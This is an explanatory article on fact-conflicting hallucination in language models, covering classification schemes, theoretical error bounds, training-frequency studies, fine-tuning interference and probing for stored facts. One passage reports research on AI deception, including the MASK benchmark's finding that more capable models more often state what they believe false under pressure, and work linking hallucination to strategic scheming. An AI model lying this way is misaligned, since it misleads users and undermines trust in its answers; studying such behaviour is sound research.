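# Fact-conflicting hallucination in language models: why false statements about established knowledge are treated as the more serious error

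## What is a fact-conflicting hallucination?

A fact-conflicting hallucination is a statement by a language model that contradicts established knowledge about the world, such as "London is the capital of France." Established knowledge here means the claims that reliable reference sources agree on when the model answers. The broader term "hallucination" covers any plausible output that is false, or that departs from the material a user supplied or from the model's own earlier text. Researchers borrowed the word from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there. NIST, the US standards agency, prefers the term "confabulation" for the same errors. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) records the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software.

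A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow a given text. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Developers build such a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, by adjusting its numerical weights. Facts in the text leave traces in those weights, and these traces are the model's stored knowledge. As *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) explains, a pretrained model only continues text, so developers add a second stage, post-training. They train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and then commonly tune it towards responses that people prefer.

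A model's stored knowledge stops growing when training stops. Many products therefore add retrieval, in which software fetches documents, for example through a web search, and places them in the model's input before it answers. A model can also abstain by declining to answer or replying that it does not know.

### Three kinds of conflict

The term "fact-conflicting" belongs to a three-way classification in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey first posted in 2023 that sorts hallucinations by what the output conflicts with.

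An input-conflicting hallucination departs from the user's instruction or the material supplied with it. In the survey's example, a user asks for a summary of a short passage about playing basketball with a friend called Hill, and the summary changes his name to Lucas. In another example from the survey, this one with a real model, Llama 3.1 70B received several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and a question about which temple in Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. The model answered Eihei-ji, a name that appeared nowhere in the paragraphs. That answer counts as input-conflicting whether or not it is true.

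A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts the model's own earlier text. For example, a model asked about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, starts by discussing Adam Silver, who holds the post, but a few sentences later discusses his predecessor, Stern, as if they were the same person.

In the fact-conflicting example, a user asks who the mother of the medieval Portuguese king Afonso II was. The model names Queen Urraca of Castile, who was his wife. His mother was Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona. Readers can catch the first error by checking the basketball passage and the second by reading the whole NBA answer, but nothing in the question or answer about Afonso II reveals this mistake, so they have to know the answer already or look it up. Zhang and colleagues remark that it could easily mislead less knowledgeable users, and later work such as *Drowzee* (2024)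 adopts both the classification and the view that this kind of error is potentially the more serious.

### How the other schemes line up

Before general-purpose chatbots, most research on hallucination concerned systems with a fixed source text, such as translators and summarisers. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, defined a hallucination as any part of a summary that the document did not support. They called it intrinsic if it misrepresented material from the document and extrinsic if it brought in material from elsewhere. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, made the two terms standard but defined them slightly differently. In their version, intrinsic output contradicts the source, while the source neither supports nor contradicts extrinsic output. Their example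 is a news text that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019. A summary that gives the date as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds a sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, even though the added sentence may be correct.

Maynez and colleagues asked trained annotators to examine one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, with three annotators per summary. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. The systems they tested are long obsolete, but the extrinsic hallucinations that were correct still matter for the definition. For example, one system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article it was summarising didn't give the year.

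When a person types only a question, there is no source text to compare the answer with. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced the older pair with factuality, meaning agreement with the world, and faithfulness, meaning agreement with the user's instruction and supplied material. They also count self-contradiction as a faithfulness error. The table shows the closest matching categories in the three schemes for five examples.

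| Output | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Intrinsic or extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill becomes Lucas in a summary | Input-conflicting | Faithfulness (context inconsistency) | Intrinsic |
| The user asks for a translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers the question | Input-conflicting | Faithfulness (instruction inconsistency) | No clear place |
| Silver becomes Stern | Context-conflicting | Faithfulness (logical inconsistency) | Intrinsic, if the earlier text counts as a source |
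| Wrong mother for Afonso II | Fact-conflicting | Factuality (contradiction) | Intrinsic, if world knowledge counts as the source |
| Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed | Fact-conflicting, on the survey's wider definition | Factuality (fabrication) | Extrinsic |

The older pair of terms doesn't fit the lower rows well because it assumes a source, and when the model is given only a question, someone has to decide what counts as the source. Ji and colleagues noticed this early. They wrote that researchers working on question answering mostly treated world knowledge as the source, which makes an ordinary factual error an intrinsic hallucination.

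Papers on hallucination use two terms inconsistently. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, "context" means the model's own earlier output, while in Huang and colleagues' scheme, "context inconsistency" means a conflict with material the user supplied. "Factual hallucination" is more confusing, because Maynez and colleagues use it for additions that are true, such as the year 2016 above, while *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, uses it for answers that contradict verified knowledge.

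### Faithful but false, unfaithful but true

Whether a statement is factual is independent of whether it is faithful to its source. Suppose a document says that Sydney is the capital of Australia (the capital is Canberra) and also makes a correct remark about Sydney's harbour. A model asked to summarise the document could produce any of four sentences.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
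|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the document | Sydney has a harbour. | Sydney is the capital of Australia. |
| Unfaithful to the document | Canberra is the capital of Australia. | Melbourne is the capital of Australia. |

The Sydney sentence is only a fact-conflicting hallucination, the Canberra sentence is only an input-conflicting one, and the Melbourne sentence is both. The two kinds can overlap, but each can also occur alone, so a model can do well on a test of one while failing a test of the other.

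The right summary depends on what the user needs it for, not on the labels. A lawyer who wants a summary of a witness statement needs the witness's mistakes left in, while a pupil revising geography does not. A summary could avoid both faults by attributing the claim to the document and adding that Australia's capital is Canberra.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) generalise this in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They argue that every definition of hallucination depends on three choices, which usually go unstated: a reference world W, which fixes what counts as true; a view V, the part of that world available to the model; and a conflict policy P, which determines what prevails when sources conflict. Given an input x, a truth function T labels each claim c in the output true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim. The Canberra sentence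 is the hallucination if W is the document, and the Sydney sentence is the hallucination if W is the real world. In their own example, a model has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when asked where he lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call that a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not.

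### Claims that nobody can check

The original definition is unclear about the value "unknown". In their formal list, Zhang and colleagues define fact-conflicting content as content that is inconsistent with established world knowledge "or cannot be verified by it". In the discussion that follows, they write that it "contradicts" established knowledge, which is much narrower. The clause about verification seems to have been added later, since the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the survey includes only the phrase "not faithful to established world knowledge".

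Zhang and colleagues count unverifiable statements as hallucinations, even sensible ones such as an idea for a research paper, to get a clear and usable standard. They report that many people would not. The standard is clear but too broad, because a person who asks for a research idea or a forecast wants something that no reference work contains yet. Liu and colleagues instead mark claims that cannot be evaluated as unknown and leave them out of the count.

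The narrow reading has its own difficulty with inventions, because they may not contradict any source. No zoology book contains the sentence "there was never a Parisian tiger", so the claim that there was one literally contradicts nothing. Huang and colleagues put such cases in a separate class, fabrication, for output that cannot be verified against established knowledge. But whether an invention is false or merely unverified depends on how complete the reference source is. In their example of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, Liu and colleagues add the rule that the official records determine each year's winner, which makes the answer "Haruki Murakami" false, because the records name Jon Fosse. Similarly, an invented court decision is false when checked against a full register of decisions, but only unsupported when checked against an encyclopedia. The narrow definition can therefore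 cover most invented people, books and cases, provided that there is a list on which they would appear if they were real.

Someone still has to decide which facts count as established. Zhang and colleagues name the lack of a single authoritative source as one reason this kind of hallucination is hard to study. Even standard examples can be disputed. Huang and colleagues mark "Thomas Edison invented the light bulb" as a contradiction because Edison improved earlier designs, but they also say that training text often repeats the claim. A grader using a simpler reference book might well mark it correct. Liu and colleagues recommend a bounded, dated reference, such as a particular snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. They accept that a test then measures agreement with that reference rather than truth itself.

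### Should factual error count as hallucination at all?

Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo, 2021. Paris had hosted the Games by then, so the answer contradicts established knowledge, but it matches everything the model learned in training. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use this case to argue that the field has conflated two problems, and they criticise the surveys by Zhang and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues by name for doing so.

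On their proposal, hallucination means inconsistency with what the model had access to. Output that conflicts with the input is intrinsic, and output that is inconsistent with the training data is extrinsic. Factuality is a separate matter of agreement with the world. The Tokyo answer is then a factual error without being a hallucination. The reverse also happens: if a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the model answers "Paris" when asked where they were according to the document, the answer is true and hallucinated. (This is the Canberra sentence again.)

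There is a serious case for the split. Bang and colleagues argue that a standard of truth outside the model can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial, whereas hallucination can be defined with respect to the model itself. They point out that TruthfulQA, a widely used set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, contains wrong reference answers. The remedies also differ, since teaching a model to abstain prevents invented answers but adds no knowledge, while retrieval supplies knowledge the model lacked. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same distinction and traces it to 2024 work by Augenstein and others.

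In practice, the internal standard is hard to separate from an external one, because evaluators cannot check an answer against trillions of tokens of training text. Bang and colleagues instead build their test questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models trained on. A test of factuality could use the same pages. For questions about things outside the training data, they ask about entities that do not exist, because training sets vary from model to model.

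A bigger difficulty is the rule that output supported by *any part* of the training data is not a hallucination. Web text contains many false claims, so under this rule a model that repeats a popular medical myth has not hallucinated, even though the myth can still harm a patient who acts on it. The same is true of a model that repeats the wrong claim when its training texts disagree.

Under Liu and colleagues' framework, the dispute can be treated as a disagreement over which reference W to use. The training data is the right reference for working out why a model went wrong and how to fix it, and for that purpose Bang and colleagues are right that stale knowledge, learned myths and inventions need separate treatment. But judging whether an answer will mislead its reader requires comparing it with the world. The claim that fact-conflicting hallucinations are the more serious kind is about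 readers, so the world is the right reference for judging it.

### Vague answers, missing answers and lies

Several other faults resemble fact-conflicting hallucination. Zhang and colleagues distinguish it from ambiguity with the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and replies "The capital of a European country", which is true but useless. An incomplete answer might promise four steps for replacing a flat tyre and stop after two. Such an answer can do harm by omission, but a reader who counts the steps can see that something is missing. Zhang and colleagues also list under-informativeness, where a model says it does not know something it should be able to answer. This misplaced abstention leaves the user without an answer, which is a different problem from leaving them with a false one.

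Definitions differ on whether a hedged error counts as a hallucination. *HalluScore* treats a wrong answer that expresses doubt as an error but not a hallucination, because the model has not presented it as fact. NIST's definition also stresses confident presentation, while Zhang and colleagues' definition has no such condition. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) extends the term to entirely correct answers that the model reached by flawed reasoning or without a proper basis in its training data. Two studies can therefore correctly report different numbers of hallucinations for the same set of answers.

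Deliberate deception differs from all of these because it depends on the model's belief and intent. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. Inaccuracy means that the belief itself is false. "Belief" here is a working term for the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another one. To test a model, they ask it about a fact under pressure to misstate it, for instance in a prompt requesting false publicity material, then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms and compare the results.

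Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Models with more correct beliefs were, if anything, more likely to contradict them under pressure, so a low rate of factual error is not evidence that a model won't deceive.

Not everyone uses intent to separate lies from mistakes. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception by its effect on the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit, because researchers have not settled whether language models have intentions. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) goes further and classifies hallucination together with deception, as the part that concerns claims about the external world. It also distinguishes behavioural deception from strategic, goal-directed deception. On any of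 these accounts, a lie about an established fact also contradicts established knowledge, and it may be worded identically to an honest mistake. Ren and colleagues need several further questions to tell the two apart, while an ordinary user usually has only the one answer.

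## Why does learning to predict text produce false statements?

Pretraining alone can lead a language model to produce false statements, even if every sentence in the training text is true. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) proves this by linking writing statements to judging whether they are true. A language model gives every possible text a probability, so it can be used to judge statements by accepting those with a probability above some threshold and rejecting the rest. A model that judges poorly by this method must also write false statements, at or above a minimum rate that can be calculated.

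### From judging statements to writing them

Every plausible statement on a subject, such as the birthdays of a large group of people, is either valid (set V) or an error (set E). "I don't know" counts as valid. The generative error rate is the probability that the model writes a statement from E.

The judging task works like an exam. Half the statements on it are valid and appear in the same proportions as in the training text. The other half are random errors, each equally likely. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and its misclassification rate is the share of the exam it gets wrong. For any model, and any training distribution free of errors, Kalai and colleagues proved that

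generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. For a person's birthday, for example, one date is correct and 364 are wrong.

The last term, δ, measures calibration in a weak sense. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total frequency of those statements in the training distribution. A weather forecaster passes a similar check if the average forecast chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rained. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much probability as a group, scaling down all their probabilities would improve its predictions.

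The proof treats the two mistakes on the exam separately. If the model accepts an error, it must give that error a probability above 1/|E|. The exam includes the error with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the model writes it at least twice as often as the exam includes it. If the model rejects valid statements, it gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|, and so at most |V|/|E| in total. But a calibrated model gives all the statements it rejects about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution, and whatever part of that total doesn't go to valid statements goes to errors. The factor of two appears here as well, because valid statements make up only half the exam.

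The bound has to allow for models that never err, such as one that always answers "I don't know" or one that recites training documents word for word. Both are badly calibrated. The reciting model assigns zero probability to true statements missing from its training set, so δ is as large as those statements' share of the distribution, and subtracting δ cancels the bound.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the same work, give an explanation that applies to any system that fits a probability distribution to text, whatever its architecture. They reject the idea that the cause is writing one word at a time, which can commit a model to a sentence it cannot finish correctly.

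### Facts that appear only once

The bound reduces a question about writing to one about judging, namely which statements are hard to classify. Misspellings are easy because spelling follows patterns, which birthdays don't. Suppose the training text never gives Mia Holdner's birthday. A model that rejects all 365 dates for her fails on the valid half of the exam, and a model that accepts all of them fails on the other half. Any mixture of the two also gets half of it wrong on average. Doubling that gives an error rate of nearly 100% on her birthday, as expected from picking a date at random.

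Across everyone's birthdays, then, the error rate should be at least about the share of birthday statements that concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. Nobody can count unseen facts directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share by counting the facts that appear exactly once. If you remove a random birthday statement from the training text, the remaining text will lack that person's birthday only if it appeared once. The share of statements whose birthday appears only once therefore estimates how often the next statement will give a new birthday.

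If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should err on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The exact theorem subtracts a few corrections from this bound, which lower it to about 19% with a billion training examples, before any allowance for δ. With a million examples, the correction for sampling error alone would lower it by 12 percentage points, so the simple version applies to very large training sets.

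The unavoidable errors behind the 20% figure fall on the birthdays that never appeared, not on those that appeared once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes an ideal learner that memorises every birthday that appeared even once and picks dates at random for the rest. Its error rate is also about 20%, so the bound can hardly be improved under these assumptions.

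By contrast, texts name each country's capital many times, so the once-seen share is close to zero and the bound no longer implies any errors. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely make mistakes about capitals or well-known birthdays such as Einstein's.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. The ideal learner declines to answer a given question as often as the writers did, and otherwise guesses. How often they declined reflects what they knew, which may have little to do with what the model has learned.

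### What the argument assumes

The birthday result needs more assumptions than the general bound. Each correct answer must be random and independent of the others, and there must be only one way to write it. The training examples must also resemble the questions that people later ask. Kalai and colleagues concede that this last assumption is unrealistic, and expect higher error rates where it fails. Where independence fails, though, error rates can be lower. For example, a model might guess an unfamiliar person's native language from their name much more accurately than chance, even if it never saw that fact.

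Calibration matters most for people who use a finished product. The general bound holds for every model, but post-training can make the calibration error δ so large that the bound no longer guarantees a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues write that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should abstain where the training text would have supplied an answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The theorem explains why a pretrained model produces false answers, but how many remain depends on later training, including whether developers' tests reward guessing.

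Invented references, which have been among the most notorious hallucinations, are also an awkward case for the theory. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which contains an earlier version of the once-seen result, says there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once. Its examples of such facts included references to books and articles, because authors and journals advertise publications in many places.

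The 2026 paper answers that the bound is only a minimum, and that a model can also misjudge statements because it represents the subject badly. For example, in the preprint's test, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one. The model makes this mistake because it receives text as tokens, which makes individual letters hard to count, and not because it lacks training text. Similarly, a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This is plausible, but it shifts the explanation from what the model has seen to how well the model can store it.

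### Limited memory

In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) ask what the best possible model does when it has too little memory to answer perfectly. To rule out gaps in the training data as a cause of error, they assume a closed world, in which the data contains every true fact and any other claim counts as false. A model with enough memory could then answer perfectly by accepting the claims it has seen and rejecting all others.

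Guo and Li proved that if facts follow no pattern and make up a very small fraction of plausible claims, a limited memory for them works best when it accepts some false claims along with the true ones. This is much like a Bloom filter, a data structure that saves space by storing a compressed record of a list. It accepts every item on the list, but also some items that are not on it.

Their model gives each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. For n facts, the minimum memory is about n × KL(μ_K‖μ_N) bits, where μ_K is the distribution of scores on facts and μ_N the distribution on non-facts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are, so separating facts from non-facts more sharply takes more memory. This is a rate-distortion theorem: it gives the least storage needed for a given level of error.

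With logarithmic loss, the standard penalty for wrong scores in training, the single best solution gives every fact the same high score and most non-facts a score of zero, but gives a fraction q of non-facts the same high score as the facts. This takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so with ten bits per fact, q is about one in a thousand, and each further bit halves it.

Wrongly accepting one in a thousand false claims produces many errors when false claims vastly outnumber true ones. Suppose 10,000 of the ten trillion possible 13-digit numbers are genuine identifiers. A model with ten bits of memory for each genuine identifier would accept about ten billion false ones. Raising the acceptance threshold doesn't help, because the false identifiers it accepts have the same score as the genuine ones. Guo and Li extend this to any yes-or-no decision rule, showing that with fixed memory, reducing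 false acceptances eventually means rejecting more true facts. A model can avoid errors by abstaining, but it needs memory to determine when to abstain.

Guo and Li tested the prediction on small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, which they trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, some non-facts scored as high as the facts. The networks' memory use was within about 12% of the theoretical minimum for their error rates. Guo and Li then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small pretrained language model, on 10,000 random identifiers or real book numbers (ISBNs), and twelve runs came within 14–22% of the minimum. Training that put more weight on recognising facts also made the small transformers accept more non-facts.

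These experiments test how models judge claims that someone else supplies. A model that would accept a false ISBN won't necessarily generate one, so the theorem doesn't show that models will write the falsehoods they accept. It does give reason to doubt that seeing a fact once is enough. The ideal learner in Kalai and colleagues' proof keeps every fact it meets, whereas real networks have limited memory. Guo and Li argue that training favours grammar and other general structure over random details because structure improves prediction more. They add that retrieval helps because a document in the prompt doesn't have to fit in the weights.

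### False and outdated training text

Both proofs assume that all the training text is true, but web text contains false statements. If 30% of the passages on a subject repeat a myth, a model that matches the text perfectly will repeat it in roughly 30% of similar passages, and this counts as correct prediction. Kalai and colleagues therefore treat their bound as a minimum and expect more errors from realistic data.

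Unlike birthday errors, learned falsehoods can come from popular myths that appear often in the training text, so more text on the subject can strengthen them. TruthfulQA, a 2022 test of common misconceptions, targeted this problem. Among the models of that time, larger ones tended to be less truthful on the test, as one would expect if they imitated their training text more closely.

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues reports that several post-training methods have reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' output. Developers can correct a well-known myth because they know about it, but they can't correct every false sentence on an obscure subject. Models may also add to the false statements they copy. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that conversational models amplified hallucinations already present in their training data.

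Some false statements come from training text that was true when it was written. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that pretraining encodes information up to a fixed cutoff date, including information that is outdated. For example, the model that named Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris Games gave an outdated answer. Cleaning the training text could not have prevented this, because the correct answer had not yet been written. Even when a fact changes before the cutoff, the model may repeat the old version because it appears in years of earlier text, so how often a claim appears is a poor guide to whether it is still true.

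### Does frequency predict error in practice?

The cleanest test of the once-seen result comes from Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained thousands of bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it, on samples of 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied how often records repeated to control the share that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

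Errors rose only half as fast as the share of once-seen facts. This is consistent with the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose as once-seen facts became more common. Miao and Kearns found the same pattern in T5 and GPT-2, two older families of language model, after fine-tuning them on 10,000 invented biographies.

They also deliberately made calibration worse. In one run with T5-small, where 28% of facts appeared once, they repeated a random 5% of the training examples ten times at the end of training. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%, apparently because the model became overconfident about facts it had learned and generated uncertain ones less often. In GPT-2 the rate fell by only 8–10%, and only when the repetition came at the start. Kalai and Vempala, who proved the theorem, reviewed the paper for the journal. The results support their account of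 the direction of the effect, but they come from small models and artificial text.

Researchers usually have to estimate how often a fact appeared in a large model's training data, because developers keep that data private. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) summarises two studies from 2023. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the number of relevant documents in the pretraining data. Mallen and colleagues found that the popularity of a person or thing predicts whether a model's stored knowledge of it is reliable, and that retrieval helps most with rare facts.

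In the largest recent test, *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who had written each of 9,108 scientific papers, giving only the title and year. Newer models have since overtaken all three. The papers came from eight disciplines and thirteen bands of citation counts. Zhong and colleagues used citations as a proxy for how often a paper appeared in the training data. They checked this by searching two large open collections of training text and found that highly cited papers appeared there more often.

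The error measure is the number of wrong or missing names divided by the number of distinct names across the true and generated lists. If Smith and Jones wrote a paper and the model answers "Smith and Brown", Brown is wrong and Jones is missing, so two of the three distinct names are errors and the error is 67%.

| Model | Papers with 0–2 citations | Papers with more than 4,096 citations |
|---|---|---|
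| GPT-4o | Over 98% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Over 98% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 98% | 17% |

Error fell as citations rose in all 24 combinations of model and discipline, with rank correlations between −0.23 and −0.55. After controls for the number of authors, title length, year and field, the odds of error fell by 34–36% with each doubling of citations.

The trend is convincing, but the 98% is weak evidence of how often a product would invent authors, because the models had to list names, with no option to abstain and no web access. They also tended to pad short lists, naming an average of 2.5 people for single-author papers, 2.3 of them wrong. Missing names don't explain the trend, which also appears when only invented names are counted. The trend doesn't prove that the models lacked the knowledge, however. GPT-4o often recognised the right author list when it saw one, which suggests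 a failure of recall.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no relationship between how rare a medical concept is and how often models invent codes for it. The study used concepts from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms, and estimated the frequency of each from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. The correlation between a concept's frequency and invented codes was −0.04. The frequency of the wording in the notes had no significant effect either.

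This exception is real but perhaps narrow. Hospitals keep discharge summaries private, so a concept's frequency there may differ from its frequency in training text. The task also requires a numerical code, and even a very common condition may rarely appear next to its code on the web. If so, the relevant fact was rare, and the study didn't measure how often it appeared. The same caution applies to citations, but Zhong and colleagues checked theirs against training text.

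### When new facts damage old ones

Which facts a model gets right depends on fine-tuning as well as on how often the facts appeared in pretraining. Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model on new material, such as a company's documentation, but the model can have trouble learning the new facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library. The model got 18% of the test questions wrong, even though most of the test questions closely resembled ones from training.

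Fine-tuning can also make a model less accurate on facts it previously answered correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained small open models on 8,000 facts that the models could already recall and 8,000 that they could not. They then tested the models on other facts, which the models had answered reliably before the training. In the main experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on those facts reached 93% early on, then dropped by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed at about 96% when the training set contained only facts the model could already recall, so the drop came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning in general.

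To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Learning a million places with realistic names cut the model's accuracy on real locations by 39 points, while learning a million with random labels cut it by no more than 4. The number of new facts was the same, so a simple lack of space can't explain the difference.

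They attribute this to interference. The model represents Bergadena and Milan in similar ways, so an update that links Bergadena to Greece also strengthens the link between Milan and Greece. In another experiment, with 10,000 places, they replaced parts of the realistic names with random characters. The damage increased with the similarity between the names' internal representations and those of real cities, from 2 points for random labels to 10 for realistic names.

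When Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from its own earlier predictions, the 15-point loss shrank to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. They did not vary how common the old facts had been in pretraining, so the experiment does not test the once-seen result. It does show that a model can start to get a fact wrong after learning it well.

### Errors on widely known facts

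Rarity does not explain every error, because models also make mistakes about famous people and well-known events. More readers could notice these mistakes than mistakes about obscure facts, which better fit the worry that fact-conflicting hallucinations mislead people who lack the knowledge to catch them. The once-seen result gives no reason to expect errors about well-known facts, since its bound falls to zero when facts appear many times. But the authorship results suggest that such errors are not negligible, since the three models still got 17–36% of the names wrong or missing for papers with thousands of citations.

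Popular myths, outdated text and interference each account for some of these errors. Competition between associations may cause others. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) treats the answer as a choice between two candidates, and gives each a prior weight based on how often it appeared in the training text and how often it appeared with the kind of task in the question. The model can then choose the more frequent candidate even when the wording of the question favours the other. For example, a model might answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia because so much text connects the two, even though its training text also states many times that the capital is Canberra. On this account, frequency can cause errors as well as prevent them, because the outcome depends on how common the right association is compared with its rivals.

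## Why do models get wrong facts they have learned?

A model can store a fact in its weights but fail to recall it when answering some questions. For example, it may fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet answer correctly when asked where Oasis played their first gig. To find out whether a model has stored a fact that it gets wrong, researchers ask for the fact in several ways, collect many answers to the same question, or look for the right answer in the model's internal activity.

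### Testing whether a model has stored a fact

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the Wikipedia text that came just before the answer, typically about 100 words, and asked it either to complete the sentence or to answer a question about the fact. A fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's gradable attempts at either task were right. To count as known, it also had to meet the same threshold on each of four questions asked without the passage, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse.

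GPT-5 and Gemini 3, two leading systems of late 2025, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% when they could first generate intermediate text, called thinking. A fact counts as not recalled if the model fails any of the four questions about it, so these figures are not error rates.

This method can show that a model holds a fact if the passage does not give the answer away. Calderon and colleagues left out facts that seemed easy to guess, but a passage can contain clues that nobody notices. Failure on every version is weaker evidence that the model lacks the fact, since another prompt might have worked.

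In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They used three open models with 7–9 billion parameters. When the models always picked the most likely next token, they answered 21% of the questions correctly, but a right answer appeared at least once in the 1,000 samples for 44% of them. Some of those right answers will be lucky guesses, since a thousand random guesses at someone's birthday would include the right date more than nine times in ten.

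Gekhman and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether a proposed answer is correct. They measured knowledge of a fact by pairing every right answer with every wrong one:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

On average, K was 40% higher with the probe's scores than with the best scores derived from the model's output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. For example, when asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. (BMW makes an engine called the B58.) The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

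Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions, so it cannot simply have memorised these answers. But its success shows only that the model's internal activity contains information about the right answer, not that the model uses that information. In the 9% of cases, the researchers also had to supply the right answer for the probe to score, so they were testing recognition rather than recall.

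### Wrong answers when the right one is decodable

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) examined models at the point where they begin an answer. They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1–8 billion parameters, and later five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion. They asked each model 500 short factual questions from the PopQA dataset. The first eight answered only 14–28% correctly.

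A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the internal state. After the last layer, the model compares the state *h* with a fixed direction *w* for each token in its vocabulary, which gives that token a score of *h · w*. Ruscio and Thompson define a margin:

M = score of the right first token − score of its strongest rival

If M is negative, the model favours some other token. For these failures, Ruscio and Thompson tried to decode the right token from the middle layers, using three decoders. They counted the token as decodable if it outscored up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces.

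| Decoder | Failures in which the right token was decodable, across eight models |
|---|---|
| The model's own final scoring step, applied to earlier layers | 23–42% |
| The same step, corrected for differences between layers | 33–43% |
| A trained probe | 27–31% |
| All three agree | 10–16% |

A control probe trained on random labels flagged 10–15% of failures, about the rate expected by chance with eight decoys. The real probe did better by 14–21 percentage points in every model. The models' internal activity therefore contains information about answers they get wrong, but in a smaller share of cases than the raw percentages suggest.

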